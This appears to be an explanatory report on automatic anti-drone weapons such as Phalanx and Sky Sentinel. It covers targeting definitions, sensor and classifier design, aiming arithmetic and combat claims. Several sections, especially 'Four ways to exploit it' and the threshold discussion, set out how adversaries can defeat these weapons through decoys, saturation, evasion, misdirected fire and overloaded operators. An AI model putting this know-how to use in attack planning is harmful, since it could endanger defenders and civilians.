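# Automatic weapons that shoot down drones, and how an adversary can exploit their narrow rules

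## What is an automatic point-defence weapon, and what makes it narrow?

An automatic point-defence weapon detects an incoming threat, aims at it and fires, with little or no human action in between. Point defence protects one place, ship or vehicle from weapons already heading for it, while area defence tries to keep the sky clear over a whole region. Navies have relied on automatic point defence for more than four decades, but drones are a newer target. Since 2022 Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on whatever they hit, and armies have rushed to buy weapons designed only to shoot drones down.

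Ship guns are the best-known automatic point-defence weapons. Phalanx, a Gatling gun that aims by its own radar, protects warships from missiles and aircraft at close range. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that the US Navy has deployed it since 1980. The US Army later put the same gun on trailers to hit rockets and mortar bombs falling towards its bases. Vehicle protection systems work over much shorter distances. Israel's Trophy, which is mounted on a tank, fires a burst of metal at an anti-tank rocket moments before the rocket would strike.

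Weapons made for use against drones are more varied. Holland Michel (2019), in *Counter-Drone Systems*, counted 537 products from 38 countries, but most of those that could stop a drone did so by jamming its signals. Eighteen used lasers, which burn through part of the airframe, and eight were drones that ram other drones. Ukraine has since come to rely heavily on these interceptor drones, which until recently brought down most of Russia's Shahed-type drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. A current model, the JetKiller, flies at up to 370 km/h and has a reach of 30 km, by the maker's figures in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine's Skyfall unveils details on JetKiller interceptor UAV*. Interceptors are only partly automatic point-defence weapons, because 30 km is a long reach for point defence and human teams operate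 many of them.

Gun turrets fit the definition better, and two of them come up repeatedly in this report. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret, combines a heavy machine gun with a camera, a laser rangefinder and aiming software. Bullfrog, an American turret, is similar but has a lighter machine gun.

These weapons run on narrow AI (software built for one task on one kind of input, with no competence outside it) or, in older ones, on plain radar processing and fixed rules, rather than on anything like a general-purpose AI model. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "AI" covers military systems with little in common, so a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. They point out that weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades, mostly in narrow roles. For the most constrained of these weapons, they think the worries are reliability,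 predictability and the chance of hitting the wrong thing. They list more worries about software that recommends people to kill, but an adversary can exploit all three of the worries about constrained weapons.

### Who selects the target

The usual definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They turn on who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though software may find and track the drone, rank it against others, time the shot and guide the round. According to its maker, Bullfrog works this way, acquiring a target and presenting it to an operator, who approves the shot (TechSpot, *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*).

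An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches. The directive requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Phalanx in its automatic mode is the standard example.

The remaining case is a weapon that nobody watches or that nobody can overrule. The directive has no separate name for it and classes it simply as an autonomous weapon. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that can no longer be overruled once it switches on its seeker after launch and looks for a target with a vision algorithm. The point-defence equivalent would be a turret that its crew leaves switched on and unattended. Such a turret would not qualify for the policy exemption that spares supervised local defence two extra rounds of senior review.

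A weapon can be semi-autonomous even if its operator selects a "specific target group" rather than a single target. The US Department of Defense directive gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as an example. A general class of targets, or a particular model of aircraft, does not count. An officer who clears a turret to fire at any Shahed that comes within range has therefore only permitted a class of targets. The turret selects which ones to fire at, so it is operating autonomously under the directive.

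The same hardware can also switch between arrangements. A human normally controls Phalanx directly, and the operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. Sky Sentinel's normal arrangement is unclear. The Kyiv Post quotes its developers as saying that once the turret has radar data, it detects, tracks, calculates and fires "all autonomously". ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* reports that it needs human authorization before each shot, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem”* notes that the public descriptions contradict each other. They may both be true if the turret has two modes, but no published account settles the question.

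Journalists usually describe the three arrangements as a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for its 2023 edition, would drop the phrase because it implies that a person continuously watches each engagement, which doesn't happen even with ordinary guided weapons.

### One class, one place, one action

People who trust these weapons mostly trust them for being narrow. The word covers three separate limits, and each of them cuts both ways.

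An automatic point-defence weapon fires at one target class, the kind of object it has permission to engage. Its software checks sensor readings against an engagement rule, a set of conditions on type, speed, course, range and zone, and the weapon fires only if they all hold. This limits harm because most objects fail at least one condition. An airliner at cruising height is out of range and a bus on a bridge is not flying, so only a fairly specific sensor error could get someone killed. US policy also limits targets in its exemption for local defence, which covers only "materiel targets". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explains that this term means equipment, not people.

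The software defines the class of targets, though, and the gun will shoot at whatever the software points it at. TechSpot reports that footage from Bullfrog's maker shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company answered that Bullfrog can identify and target people but cannot engage them without human oversight. That may well be true, but the protection is then only as reliable as the code and the people who control the settings.

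An opponent can learn which class of targets the weapon fires at by sending various objects towards it and noting which ones draw fire. Makers also publish some of this information. The lighter version of Bullfrog can engage drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), according to the maker's figures in Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). The Geran-5, one of Russia's jet drones, has a maximum take-off weight of about 850 kg, according to Rzeczpospolita. A published weight limit need not match the rule in the software, so the gap may mean nothing in practice. A more durable weakness is that some sensors recognise drones from a stored library. Holland Michel warned in 2019 that even frequently updated libraries would never cover every drone in use.

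The weapon also defends one place. The US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or to break off or ask the operator. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, reads this as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons without limits on time and area. For a gun on a bridge, short range sets much of the limit on area. Thirty turrets, the upper end of the Ukrainian fundraising platform United24's estimate for a city, would cover at most 94 square kilometres if each reaches 1 km, and Kyiv spans more than 800. The guns therefore stand next to the things they protect, and planners can identify beforehand which neighbourhood a mistake would damage. Kyiv's authorities could tell residents to keep away from their windows when the turrets fire, as NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided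 robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports. The danger area is larger than the defended one, because a heavy machine-gun bullet that misses flies on for several kilometres.

An opponent can map a turret's position and reach, just as planners can. A turret on a bridge is visible from the street, and its tracers are visible from much further away. Ukraine bans filming air defences in action, which suggests how valuable their positions are to the other side. Sky Sentinel's exact range is classified, but an opponent can estimate it because the gun is a standard M2 Browning, whose performance has been public for generations.

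Finally, the weapon has one permitted action: to fire at the object or, for an interceptor drone, to ram it. It does not pursue the attacker back to base or change the overall plan. Wood and colleagues contrast such constrained weapons with "full mission autonomy", in which a system receives a broad goal and works out its own way to reach it. When a narrow weapon errs, it fires a burst it should not have, and a supervisor who notices can prevent the next one. Having only one response also makes the weapon predictable to an opponent. Any object that satisfies the engagement rule will use up the defender's ammunition and occupy the gun for a few seconds, even if the object is harmless.

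The predictability that makes a narrow weapon safer also makes it easier to exploit. Because the weapon responds in the same way to the same input, engineers can test it thoroughly, and an enemy can probe it in much the same way. The US Department of Defense recognises this problem and wants sufficient confidence that these weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That standard is far harder to meet than working against targets on a range, because an adversary can see the results and try again.

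### Sixteen seconds, or six

The case for automating the shot is that a gun has only seconds to destroy an incoming drone. If the gun has range *R* and the drone flies straight at it at speed *v*, the time available is *t* = *R* / *v*. Bullfrog's lighter version has an effective range of 800 m. That gives it about 16 seconds against a propeller-driven Shahed flying at 185 km/h (51 m/s), and just under 6 seconds against a drone flying at 500 km/h (139 m/s).

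Current reporting supports both speeds. Rzeczpospolita gives about 180 km/h for the Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed-136, and the Kyiv Post puts Shaheds at under 200 km/h. The jet-powered models are much faster. Nearly all the public figures for them come from Ukrainian military intelligence. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence shows Russian jet drone components* (2025) gives the agency's figures for the Geran-3; Online.ua's *DIU published data on the Russian jet drone "Geran-4"* gives those for the Geran-4; and UNN's *The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine revealed the specifications of a new modification* gives those for a version of the Geran-5 that Russia began using in early autumn 2026.

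| Drone | Speed (km/h) | Source | Time to cover 800 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 (propeller) | about 180 | Rzeczpospolita | 16 s |
| Geran-3 (jet) | 300–370 | Ukrainska Pravda | 8–10 s |
| Geran-4 (jet) | up to 500 | Online.ua | 5.8 s |
| Geran-5 (jet), earlier version | 450–600, cruising | Rzeczpospolita | 5–6 s |
| Geran-5 (jet), newer version | up to 1,000 in some manoeuvres | UNN | 2.9 s |

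These times are rough. Hitting a drone in the last couple of hundred metres is of little use, since a 50 kg warhead that explodes there may still cause the damage the attacker intended. However, a drone that flies past to one side of the gun can stay in range for longer than one that flies straight at it, and some drones slow down to steer into their target, as the expert NV interviewed says one did in an attempted strike on a Kyiv bridge. The defender cannot count on a slow approach, since Ukrainian intelligence found that the Geran-3 reaches its top speed mainly over defended areas and in its final descent.

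Aiming takes up part of the time. A machine-gun bullet needs more than a second to travel 800 metres. In one second, a Geran-4 crossing in front of the gun at 500 km/h moves 139 metres, about forty times its own length, so the gunner has to aim where the drone will be. LB.ua's *Зенітно-кулеметний батальйон на Сумщині отримав партію роботизованих турелей. Що про них відомо* (2026) quotes a soldier whose battalion received a batch of Sky Sentinels. He says the turret calculates this lead in a fraction of a second, to within a metre, and that this is practically impossible for a person. He was praising new equipment in an official announcement, so the one-metre accuracy may be overstated, but the comparison with a human gunner seems right.

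But this is an argument for automating the aim, not the permission to fire. Ukrainian crews aiming by hand shot down propeller-driven Shaheds for years. Holland Michel considered an even slower drone, a commercial model approaching a crowd at 15 metres a second. If a security team identifies it at 750 metres, they have at most 50 seconds to choose a response. Radar can detect even a jet-powered drone well before it comes within range of the gun, so an operator could approve the target early and leave the rest to the machine.

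This arrangement fails when too many drones arrive at once. Suppose each approval takes two seconds, which is fast for someone who actually looks at the picture. If three Geran-4s appear together at the edge of the gun's range, approving them will take the whole six seconds, before the gun has fired at the last one. Earlier warning helps, but a larger group of drones would use up the extra time. Such attacks are why Phalanx has an automatic mode, and why the human role tends to shrink from selecting each target to supervising a weapon that selects its own.

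### Four ways to exploit it

The US Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of a weapon's "failure", alongside software errors and human mistakes. Against a narrow point-defence weapon, an opponent has four broad options:

1. Exhaust it, by sending decoys (objects that pass for real threats) or a saturation attack, with more simultaneous targets than the defence can engage in time.
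2. Stay outside its class, by changing how a threat looks or behaves so that the software does not classify it as a target.
3. Misdirect its fire, by bringing about a situation in which a friendly or civilian object satisfies the engagement rule and the defender's own gun does the damage.
4. Exploit its supervisor, by overloading or misleading an operator who may already suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

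## How does the weapon decide that something is a drone and fire?

The decision to fire a point-defence weapon follows much the same steps whether a person or a computer makes it. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat list four steps: detect an object, identify it, decide whether and how to engage it, and defeat it. In the command systems they describe, operators still carry out the last three by hand, one radar track at a time. In an automatic weapon, software does most of that work.

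Suppose a Geran-4 is flying at 500 km/h towards a Kyiv bridge that a Sky Sentinel turret defends. If a radar detects the drone 10 km away, the drone will arrive in 72 seconds. The gun becomes effective at roughly 1 km, when the drone is about 7 seconds away. The system has the 65 seconds before that to track the drone, classify it and aim the gun for the first time.

### What each sensor measures

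A radar sends pulses of radio waves and times their echoes. The delay gives the range, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. If the object is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo returns at a slightly different frequency. This change is the Doppler shift, *f* = 2*v* / *λ*, where *v* is the speed along the line to the radar and *λ* is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a small quadcopter approaching at 15 m/s shifts the echo by 1,000 hertz.

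A gull and a drone approaching at 15 m/s both shift the frequency of the radar echo by 1,000 hertz, and a large bird reflects about as much radio energy as a small drone. The drone's spinning rotors distinguish it from the bird. If a rotor has two 12 cm blades and turns 100 times a second, the blade tips move at about 75 m/s. One blade moves towards the radar much faster than the drone does while the opposite blade moves away, so the echo contains a band of frequencies about 5,000 hertz to either side of the drone's own shift. The echo also flickers 200 times a second, as each blade passes the angle at which it reflects best. A gull's echo has a narrower band and a slower flicker, because its wings beat around three times a second and its wingtips move at a few metres per second. Engineers call this pattern of frequencies and flicker the micro-Doppler signature.

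Wind turbines and ventilation fans can produce a similar signature, and a wedding photographer's quadcopter has the same rotors as one carrying a grenade. The radar also needs the blades to be moving at least partly toward or away from it. This suits a quadcopter, whose rotors lie flat, but a Shahed has one propeller at the back, and seen from straight ahead its blades move mostly across the beam. A jet-powered Geran has no propeller. Its speed distinguishes it from birds but makes it easier to confuse with crewed aircraft, since an airliner below 3,000 metres can easily be flying at over 400 km/h.

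Radar also struggles with small drones and with anything close to the ground, according to Holland Michel. Radio receivers were slightly more common than radar in his 2019 survey, with 159 products against 147. They pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, and some can also locate the operator. In a city they have to separate those signals from phone mast and two-way radio transmissions, and from the interference produced by power lines and LED lights. A drone that follows a stored route may transmit no signal for them to detect.

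Microphones were much rarer, appearing in 34 products. These systems match engine noise against a library of recordings, and a Shahed's piston engine sounds a lot like a moped. Sound also takes nearly 9 seconds to travel 3 km, and a Geran-4 flies another 1.2 km in that time, so microphones are better for early warning than for aiming.

Cameras record shape, and infrared cameras record heat. Holland Michel warns that they can confuse a drone with a bird or an aeroplane, and that they do worse in poor visibility or when the sun is behind the drone. A camera alone also can't measure distance, so a gull with a wingspan of 1.25 metres at 500 metres looks as wide as a Shahed with a wingspan of 2.5 metres at 1 km. A laser rangefinder resolves this ambiguity by timing the reflection of a light pulse, as a radar times an echo.

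Since the sensors fail in different conditions, designers often combine them. Of the 323 products in the survey that could detect drones, at least 133 used more than one type of sensor. Typically a radar or radio receiver makes the first detection and then directs a camera to the spot. Even when combined, radar and cameras need a clear line of sight, and between tall buildings a drone may be visible for only a couple of seconds.

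### From echoes to a track

A single echo gives only one position, so software joins successive echoes into a track. It predicts where the object should be at the next measurement, looks for an echo near that place, and uses the difference to correct its estimate of speed and course. The search radar on Phalanx turns 90 times a minute, according to the naval-weapons reference site NavWeaps, so it measures each object every two-thirds of a second. A missile at 300 m/s moves 200 metres between measurements. If another object is near the predicted position, the software can add the wrong echo to the track, and the track can jump to that object.

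Tracking software also has to filter out trees, buildings and waves, which it does largely by discarding things that don't move. Holland Michel notes that drones that hover or rise straight up are harder to detect automatically, and this filtering may be why. Filtering out a fixed background is an old technique, though. NavWeaps reports that in sea trials in 1977, Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands, even under heavy jamming.

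### Fixed conditions: Phalanx

Phalanx can decide to fire without working out what kind of object it is tracking. NavWeaps, in an account from 2009, lists three conditions that its software checks:

1. The range is decreasing. The weapon discards anything outbound.
2. The object could manoeuvre to hit the ship, given its heading and speed.
3. The object's speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

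The software also assigns each threat a priority and can process up to six at once. Separate stops in the software and the mount prevent the gun from firing into the ship's own structure.

An engineer can use these conditions to predict how Phalanx would respond to an object it has never encountered. A helicopter flying away fails the first condition. A gull fails the third if the minimum speed is higher than a bird's. A friendly jet flying straight at the ship at a missile's speed passes all three, and nothing in the rule excludes it, because Phalanx does not read the coded replies that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves (identification friend or foe, or IFF).

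This weapon therefore identifies targets by how they fly, and anything that flies like an anti-ship missile counts as one. The rule relies on measurements, so an error in the measured course could make an object that will miss the ship appear to be heading for it.

According to public figures, the search radar acquires a threat about 10 nautical miles away, the tracking radar locks on at about 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. A missile flying at 300 m/s would reach the ship roughly 62, 31 and 12 seconds after passing those points.

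The current version needs a more complicated rule. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System CIWS Product Brochure* (2024) lists an infrared camera with its own automatic tracker, and advertises the gun against speedboats, helicopters and floating mines as well as missiles. Floating mines barely move, so a single pair of speed limits set for missiles cannot cover all these targets. The manufacturer says the weapon can autonomously do everything from searching to checking the kill. In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat and recommends firing, but the operator fires the gun.

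### Trained classifiers: the newer turrets

A newer turret can also classify an object by its appearance, using a program trained on images. Engineers collect thousands of pictures with labels such as "drone", "bird" and "aeroplane", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, until its output matches the labels as often as possible. For a new picture, the program produces a score for each label, say 0.93 for "drone". The weapon treats the object as a drone if that score is above a threshold the designers chose.

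Nobody can read those numbers as a rule, the way they can read Phalanx's three conditions, so engineers have to test the classifier on pictures that were not in the training set. This gives an error rate for pictures of that kind, but no guarantee about others. If nearly all the drones in the training pictures were dark shapes against a bright sky, the program may respond partly to the sky. A score of 0.93 also doesn't necessarily mean a 93% chance that the object is a drone. The actual chance depends partly on how common drones are over the bridge compared with how common they were in the training pictures.

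The Geran-5 illustrates the difference. Rzeczpospolita describes a tube-shaped fuselage with a conventional tail, closer to a cheap cruise missile than to the triangular Shahed. If a weapon's speed rule excluded the Geran-5 for being too fast, engineers could raise the maximum and know in advance that the rule would cover it. If the weapon used a classifier trained only on Shaheds, engineers would need pictures of the new drone to find out whether the classifier accepted its shape, and they might then have to retrain it.

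If the weapon fires under fixed conditions, a patient opponent can infer the exact limits by observing it, though the operator can change them. A trained classifier's boundary is harder to map, but it is likely to have strange gaps, and an attacker can deliberately find some of them with adversarial examples.

The two methods usually work together. A turret that recognises drones by their shape still needs fixed limits on range and firing direction. The classifier checks only one condition of the engagement rule, the type of target.

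Threat assessment considers more than either method does. Grigoraș and Mușat include the rules of engagement, the tactical situation and even the geopolitical climate among the factors in deciding whether to engage. A gun turret can't sense the geopolitical climate, so commanders have to consider such factors beforehand, when they choose the weapon's limits or decide whether to switch it on.

### How Sky Sentinel aims

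Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones* gives the developers' account of the turret. He wrote it for UNITED24 Media, the news outlet of the platform that raises money for the turrets, so it is partly an advertisement. But the order of steps it describes is plausible and agrees with later descriptions.

The turret first receives radar data showing roughly where to point its camera. It needs this cue because a camera that can see detail at long range has a narrow field of view. A camera with a 2-degree view would have to point in 180 directions to cover the horizon once, and more to cover the sky above it.

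The software then has to distinguish drones from birds and lock the camera onto the drone. Kabachynskyi writes that the turret must keep this visual lock throughout the engagement. The camera gives the drone's direction, the laser gives its distance, and repeated measurements give its speed and course.

Next the turret calculates where to aim. If **p** is the drone's position relative to the gun, **v** is its velocity and *s*(*t*) is the distance a bullet covers in time *t*, the software needs the time at which

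|**p** + **v***t*| = *s*(*t*).

The left side of the equation is how far away the drone will be, and the right side is how far the bullet will have flown. A computer can solve this by repeated guessing. It starts with the bullet's flight time to the drone's present position, predicts where the drone will be after that time, calculates the flight time to the new position, and repeats until the flight time barely changes. It then raises the barrel to allow for gravity and corrects for wind.

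The newsletter austereaero calls this "fundamentally a prediction problem", and some arithmetic supports that. Suppose a Geran-4 crosses in front of the gun 800 metres away, and the bullet takes 1.2 seconds to get there. The gun must aim about 167 metres ahead of the drone. A 5% error in the measured speed would put the burst 8 metres off, and the drone is about 3.5 metres long.

Errors in measuring distance matter much less. The soldier who credited the turret with one-metre accuracy also says, in LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* (2026), that the rangefinder is accurate to between 20 and 50 cm. An error of half a metre would shift the aiming point by only about 10 cm. But to aim within a metre, the software would have to know the drone's speed to within about 0.8 m/s. That seems achievable after many measurements if the drone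 flies straight, but it isn't if the drone turns after the gun has fired. A turn with an acceleration of 1 *g*, fairly gentle for a jet aircraft, would move the drone 7 metres from its predicted position before the bullet arrived.

The mount also has to be precise. The lead engineer told Kabachynskyi that play in the moving parts was among the biggest difficulties, and the article says that a shift of one millimetre can cause an error of several dozen metres at range. The size of the error depends on where the shift occurs. A one-millimetre shift at the end of a barrel just over a metre long would move the aim by about 0.9 metres at 1 km, while the same shift in a gear 5 cm from the axis of rotation would move it by 20 metres. The article's figure is therefore believable for play near the axis. This is a reason to expect mass-produced turrets to vary more than prototypes, and the lead developer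 says that play is harder to find and fix in mass production.

### The burst, and what follows it

The turret fires ordinary, unguided bullets. BBC News Ukraine's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), based on a visit to several of the Kyiv turrets, gives a rate of 750 to 850 rounds a minute, or about 13 a second. A Geran-4 flying across the line of fire covers more than 10 metres, three times its own length, between bullets, so it can pass through an accurate burst untouched. Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, which reduces the gap to less than 2 metres.

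A drone flying almost straight at the gun is much easier to hit, because the gun hardly has to aim ahead of it and successive bullets travel along nearly the same line as the drone. This is another advantage of putting the turret on the bridge it defends. NV quotes an Air Force reserve officer who describes the burst as a cloud of shrapnel that the drone flies into. Ordinary machine-gun bullets don't burst in flight, so he may have been speaking loosely about the spread of the bullets, or thinking of larger guns with exploding shells.

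Phalanx also corrects its aim during the burst. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, and the computer steers the gun to close the gap between them. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target. Published descriptions of Sky Sentinel don't mention this kind of correction. If it has none, a small constant error in the mount or the wind estimate would throw off every round in the burst.

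The last step is to check whether the target has been destroyed. Phalanx counts a kill if the object vanishes from the radar, or if it abruptly changes speed and direction while its airframe breaks up. The gun then moves on to the next threat or stops. GulfLINK, a US Department of Defense site about the 1991 Gulf War, lists "cease fire" among the functions that Phalanx performs automatically. The check matters because Phalanx would empty its full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds at its highest rate of fire. A damaged drone may still reach its target if the weapon stops too early, and firing for too long wastes time that the weapon needs for the next threat.

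Grigoraș and Mușat say that in drone defences generally, operators confirm the result by eye or through sensor data, and send more weapons if the first has failed. Sky Sentinel's procedure is not public.

### What officials have confirmed about Sky Sentinel

Public information about Sky Sentinel comes from people with very different knowledge and interests. РБК-Україна's *У Києві працюють понад 12 турелей Sky Sentinel* separates the Air Force's confirmation from the developers' description of the design. Yurii Ihnat, the Air Force spokesman, is the main official source.

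| Claim | Who makes it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The turrets in Kyiv are Sky Sentinels, and they have shot down jet drones | Air Force spokesman | РБК-Україна |
| The turrets use machine vision when they shoot drones down | Air Force spokesman | Kyiv Independent |
| The practical range is about 1 km or slightly more, if the drone approaches at a good angle | Air Force spokesman | Rzeczpospolita |
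| The effective range is 2 km, or 500 m in fog | Company that operates the Kyiv turrets | BBC News Ukraine |
| The turret can tell a bird from a Shahed, allows for wind, and can hit targets flying at 800 km/h | Developers | Kabachynskyi |

The official statements leave unclear whether the turrets use a trained classifier to recognise drones. The Kyiv Independent quotes Ihnat as saying on national television that "machine vision is used in the shooting down". This could mean that software recognises the drone, or only that the camera follows a dark spot across the sky so that the gun can aim at it, which requires no trained classifier. The developers' remark about birds suggests that there is one, but they have published neither its design nor its error rate. The turrets have hit Geran-5s, so either the software can handle that shape or it does not depend on shape.

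Ihnat also said that AI had "eliminated human error". Rzeczpospolita rightly objects that automated systems can still have classification, measurement, software and mechanical errors. The summary of the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) describes a turret built with commercial off-the-shelf sensors and lists short range and bad weather as its weaknesses. The operating company's figure for fog is 500 metres, which a Geran-4 covers in 3.6 seconds.

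Reports differ on whether a person approves each shot. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* paraphrases Ihnat as saying that the turrets can open fire without direct operator intervention. BBC News Ukraine, however, reports that an operator dozens of kilometres away confirms the shot with one button. The BBC account is more specific, at least for the turrets in Kyiv.

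### Ten drones among a thousand objects

Even when a classifier is very good, about half of its alarms can be false. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 objects pass over a site in a day and 10 of them are hostile drones. If the classifier catches 98% of the hostile drones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 990 objects, it will produce an average of 9.8 correct alarms and 9.9 false ones that day.

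Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 objects are hostile and the classifier is the same. It produces 98 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so about 92% of the alarms are real. Nothing about the software has changed. The proportion of hostile objects, which statisticians call the base rate, has gone up. In general, if a fraction *b* of the objects is hostile, the classifier catches a fraction *c* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *w* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

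*cb* / (*cb* + *w*(1 − *b*)).

This is why a maker's accuracy figure alone is little help in deciding whether to trust an alarm. The buyer also needs to know what flies over the site.

At an airport the result is far worse. Suppose 1,000 objects still pass each day but only one hostile drone comes in a year. The classifier would produce about ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, and only one real alarm. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Holland Michel cites US Federal Aviation Administration tests in which separating real detections from false ones in cluttered surroundings took "a high level of manpower".

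The example counts one decision per object, whereas a camera may take 25 pictures a second. If each picture of a gull had an independent 1% chance of being classified as a drone, and one such classification were enough to make the weapon fire, it would fire at a gull in view for two seconds about 40% of the time. Designers can avoid this by requiring the classifier to give the same answer over many pictures. This works well against random errors but does little when a gull looks like a drone in every picture.

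### Where to put the threshold

Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the score an object needs before the weapon treats it as a drone, but some real drones will then score too low. For example, a stricter setting might wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless objects but catch only 80% of hostile ones.

| Setting | Front line, per day (100 hostile, 900 others) | Airport, per year (1 hostile, about 365,000 others) |
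|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 98%, wrongly flags 1% | 2 missed, 9 false alarms | 0.02 missed, 3,650 false alarms |
| Strict: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 20 missed, 0.09 false alarms | 0.2 missed, 37 false alarms |

On the front line, the strict setting avoids about nine wasted bursts a day but lets through 18 more drones, which few commanders would accept. At the airport, it removes more than 3,600 false alarms a year and raises the chance of missing the one real drone from 2% to 20%. The airport may well find that worthwhile, and might want an even stricter setting.

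The right setting also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a missed drone does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, it makes sense to fire when the probability that the object is hostile exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed drone is 20 times as bad as a wasted burst, the gun should fire when that probability is above about 5%. If a false alarm could bring down an airliner and is 100 times as bad as a missed drone, the gun should fire only when the probability is above about 99%.

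Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, so Kyiv no longer has to weigh the risk of shooting down a civilian aircraft, the worst kind of false alarm. The front line is more complicated than the example suggests, because many of the drones there belong to the defender, and shooting one down is a much worse mistake than firing at a bird. A loose setting suits a front line only if something other than the classifier protects friendly drones.

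A better classifier or a second sensor can reduce both kinds of mistake. If radar and camera each catch 98% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 1% of the others, and their errors are independent, then requiring both to agree catches 96% and wrongly flags only 0.01%, which is far better than the strict setting above. In practice their errors won't be fully independent, because a small object close to the rooftops is difficult for both. Requiring agreement also means that an attacker can get through by defeating just one sensor, whereas a decoy has to deceive only one if either sensor alone can trigger the gun.

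An adversary can exploit either side of this trade-off. Decoys and misdirected fire depend on false alarms, while evasion depends on misses. A saturation attack causes misses even if the classifier identifies every object correctly, because the gun runs out of time, and each false alarm uses up a few more seconds. An overloaded supervisor can make both kinds of mistake. Defending against one method also tends to make another easier. The obvious response to an unfamiliar drone getting through is to lower the threshold, but cruder decoys will then draw fire. If the defender raises it again to save ammunition, a real drone needs less disguise to get past the gun.

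## How well have these weapons worked in combat?

Ukrainian gun turrets have shot down drones in combat, including fast jet-powered ones, but they fail more often than they succeed, according to the best public figure. A senior Air Force officer told parliament in October 2026 that they were about 28% effective on average. Earlier claims sounded much better, largely because they included only successes.

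### Six Shaheds in 2025

In June 2025 a Ukrainian officer told Business Insider that Sky Sentinel had shot down at least six drones in combat, according to DroneXL (2025). Telegraf's *Убийца шахедов* (2025), published in late May and based on information from United24, says one prototype had shot down four Shaheds. Glavcom's *Понад 12 турелей стали на захист Києва* still gave the figure as four in autumn 2026. Charter97's *NI* (2025), which relays an article from The National Interest, says the turret shot down six Shaheds in tests.

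Perhaps the count rose from four to six within a few weeks, and a later writer mistook combat for testing. Checking this would require the dates and places of the six engagements, and radar tracks or wreckage, but none of the four accounts includes them. The accounts also omit the number of attempts, so a perfect record of six out of six is the most favorable reading of the claim.

Even on that reading, six successes in a row are weak evidence that the turret is reliable. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the engagements are independent, the chance of six straight successes is *p*⁶. The usual 95% confidence interval excludes any value of *p* that would make this less than 2.5% likely. Solving *p*⁶ = 0.025 gives *p* = 0.54, so the interval runs from about 54% to 100%. For four out of four, it starts at about 40%. The turret would need about 35 successes in a row to show with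 the same confidence that it works more than 90% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the engagements were independent and that all of them were reported. Six Shaheds following the same route on one clear night would be closer to one trial than to six. Unreported failures would distort the result more. A turret with a 28% success rate has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of shooting down six out of six, but it would need only about 21 engagements, on average, to get six kills. The prototype may well have done better than 28%, since propeller-driven Shaheds are easier targets than jets, but the published count isn't enough to show whether it did.

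### From one prototype to about 200 turrets

By February 2026 donors had given $3.3 million for 22 Sky Sentinel turrets, according to UNITED24's *Sky Sentinel Fundraiser Completed* (2026). That spring the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that a privately run air-defence group had used one to shoot down a Shahed and a Zala reconnaissance drone in the Kharkiv region. He posted footage of the turret at work, as Focus' *Перша приватна група ППО збила "Шахед" над Харковом* reports. The footage, if genuine, is decent evidence that the turret can hit a drone, but it doesn't show how often the turret succeeds, because the ministry chooses which videos to post.

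Five more turrets reached the Sumy region in August. UNITED24 (2026) wrote that one of them was already on combat duty and had "proven its effectiveness", but gave no figures. The General Staff also praised the turret's performance against fast drones, but according to LB.ua, that performance was in exercises.

On 5 October, Air Force spokesman Ihnat said that turrets had shot down several kinds of Russian drone, including the jet-powered Geran-5. He admitted that he had doubted they could cope with such fast targets, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*. He gave no numbers. Wreckage could confirm individual Geran-5 losses, since the drone looks quite unlike a Shahed, but 12.7 mm bullet holes wouldn't prove that a turret shot it down, because ordinary machine-gun crews fire the same calibre. Matching the turrets'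 firing logs with Air Force radar tracks would be a better check.

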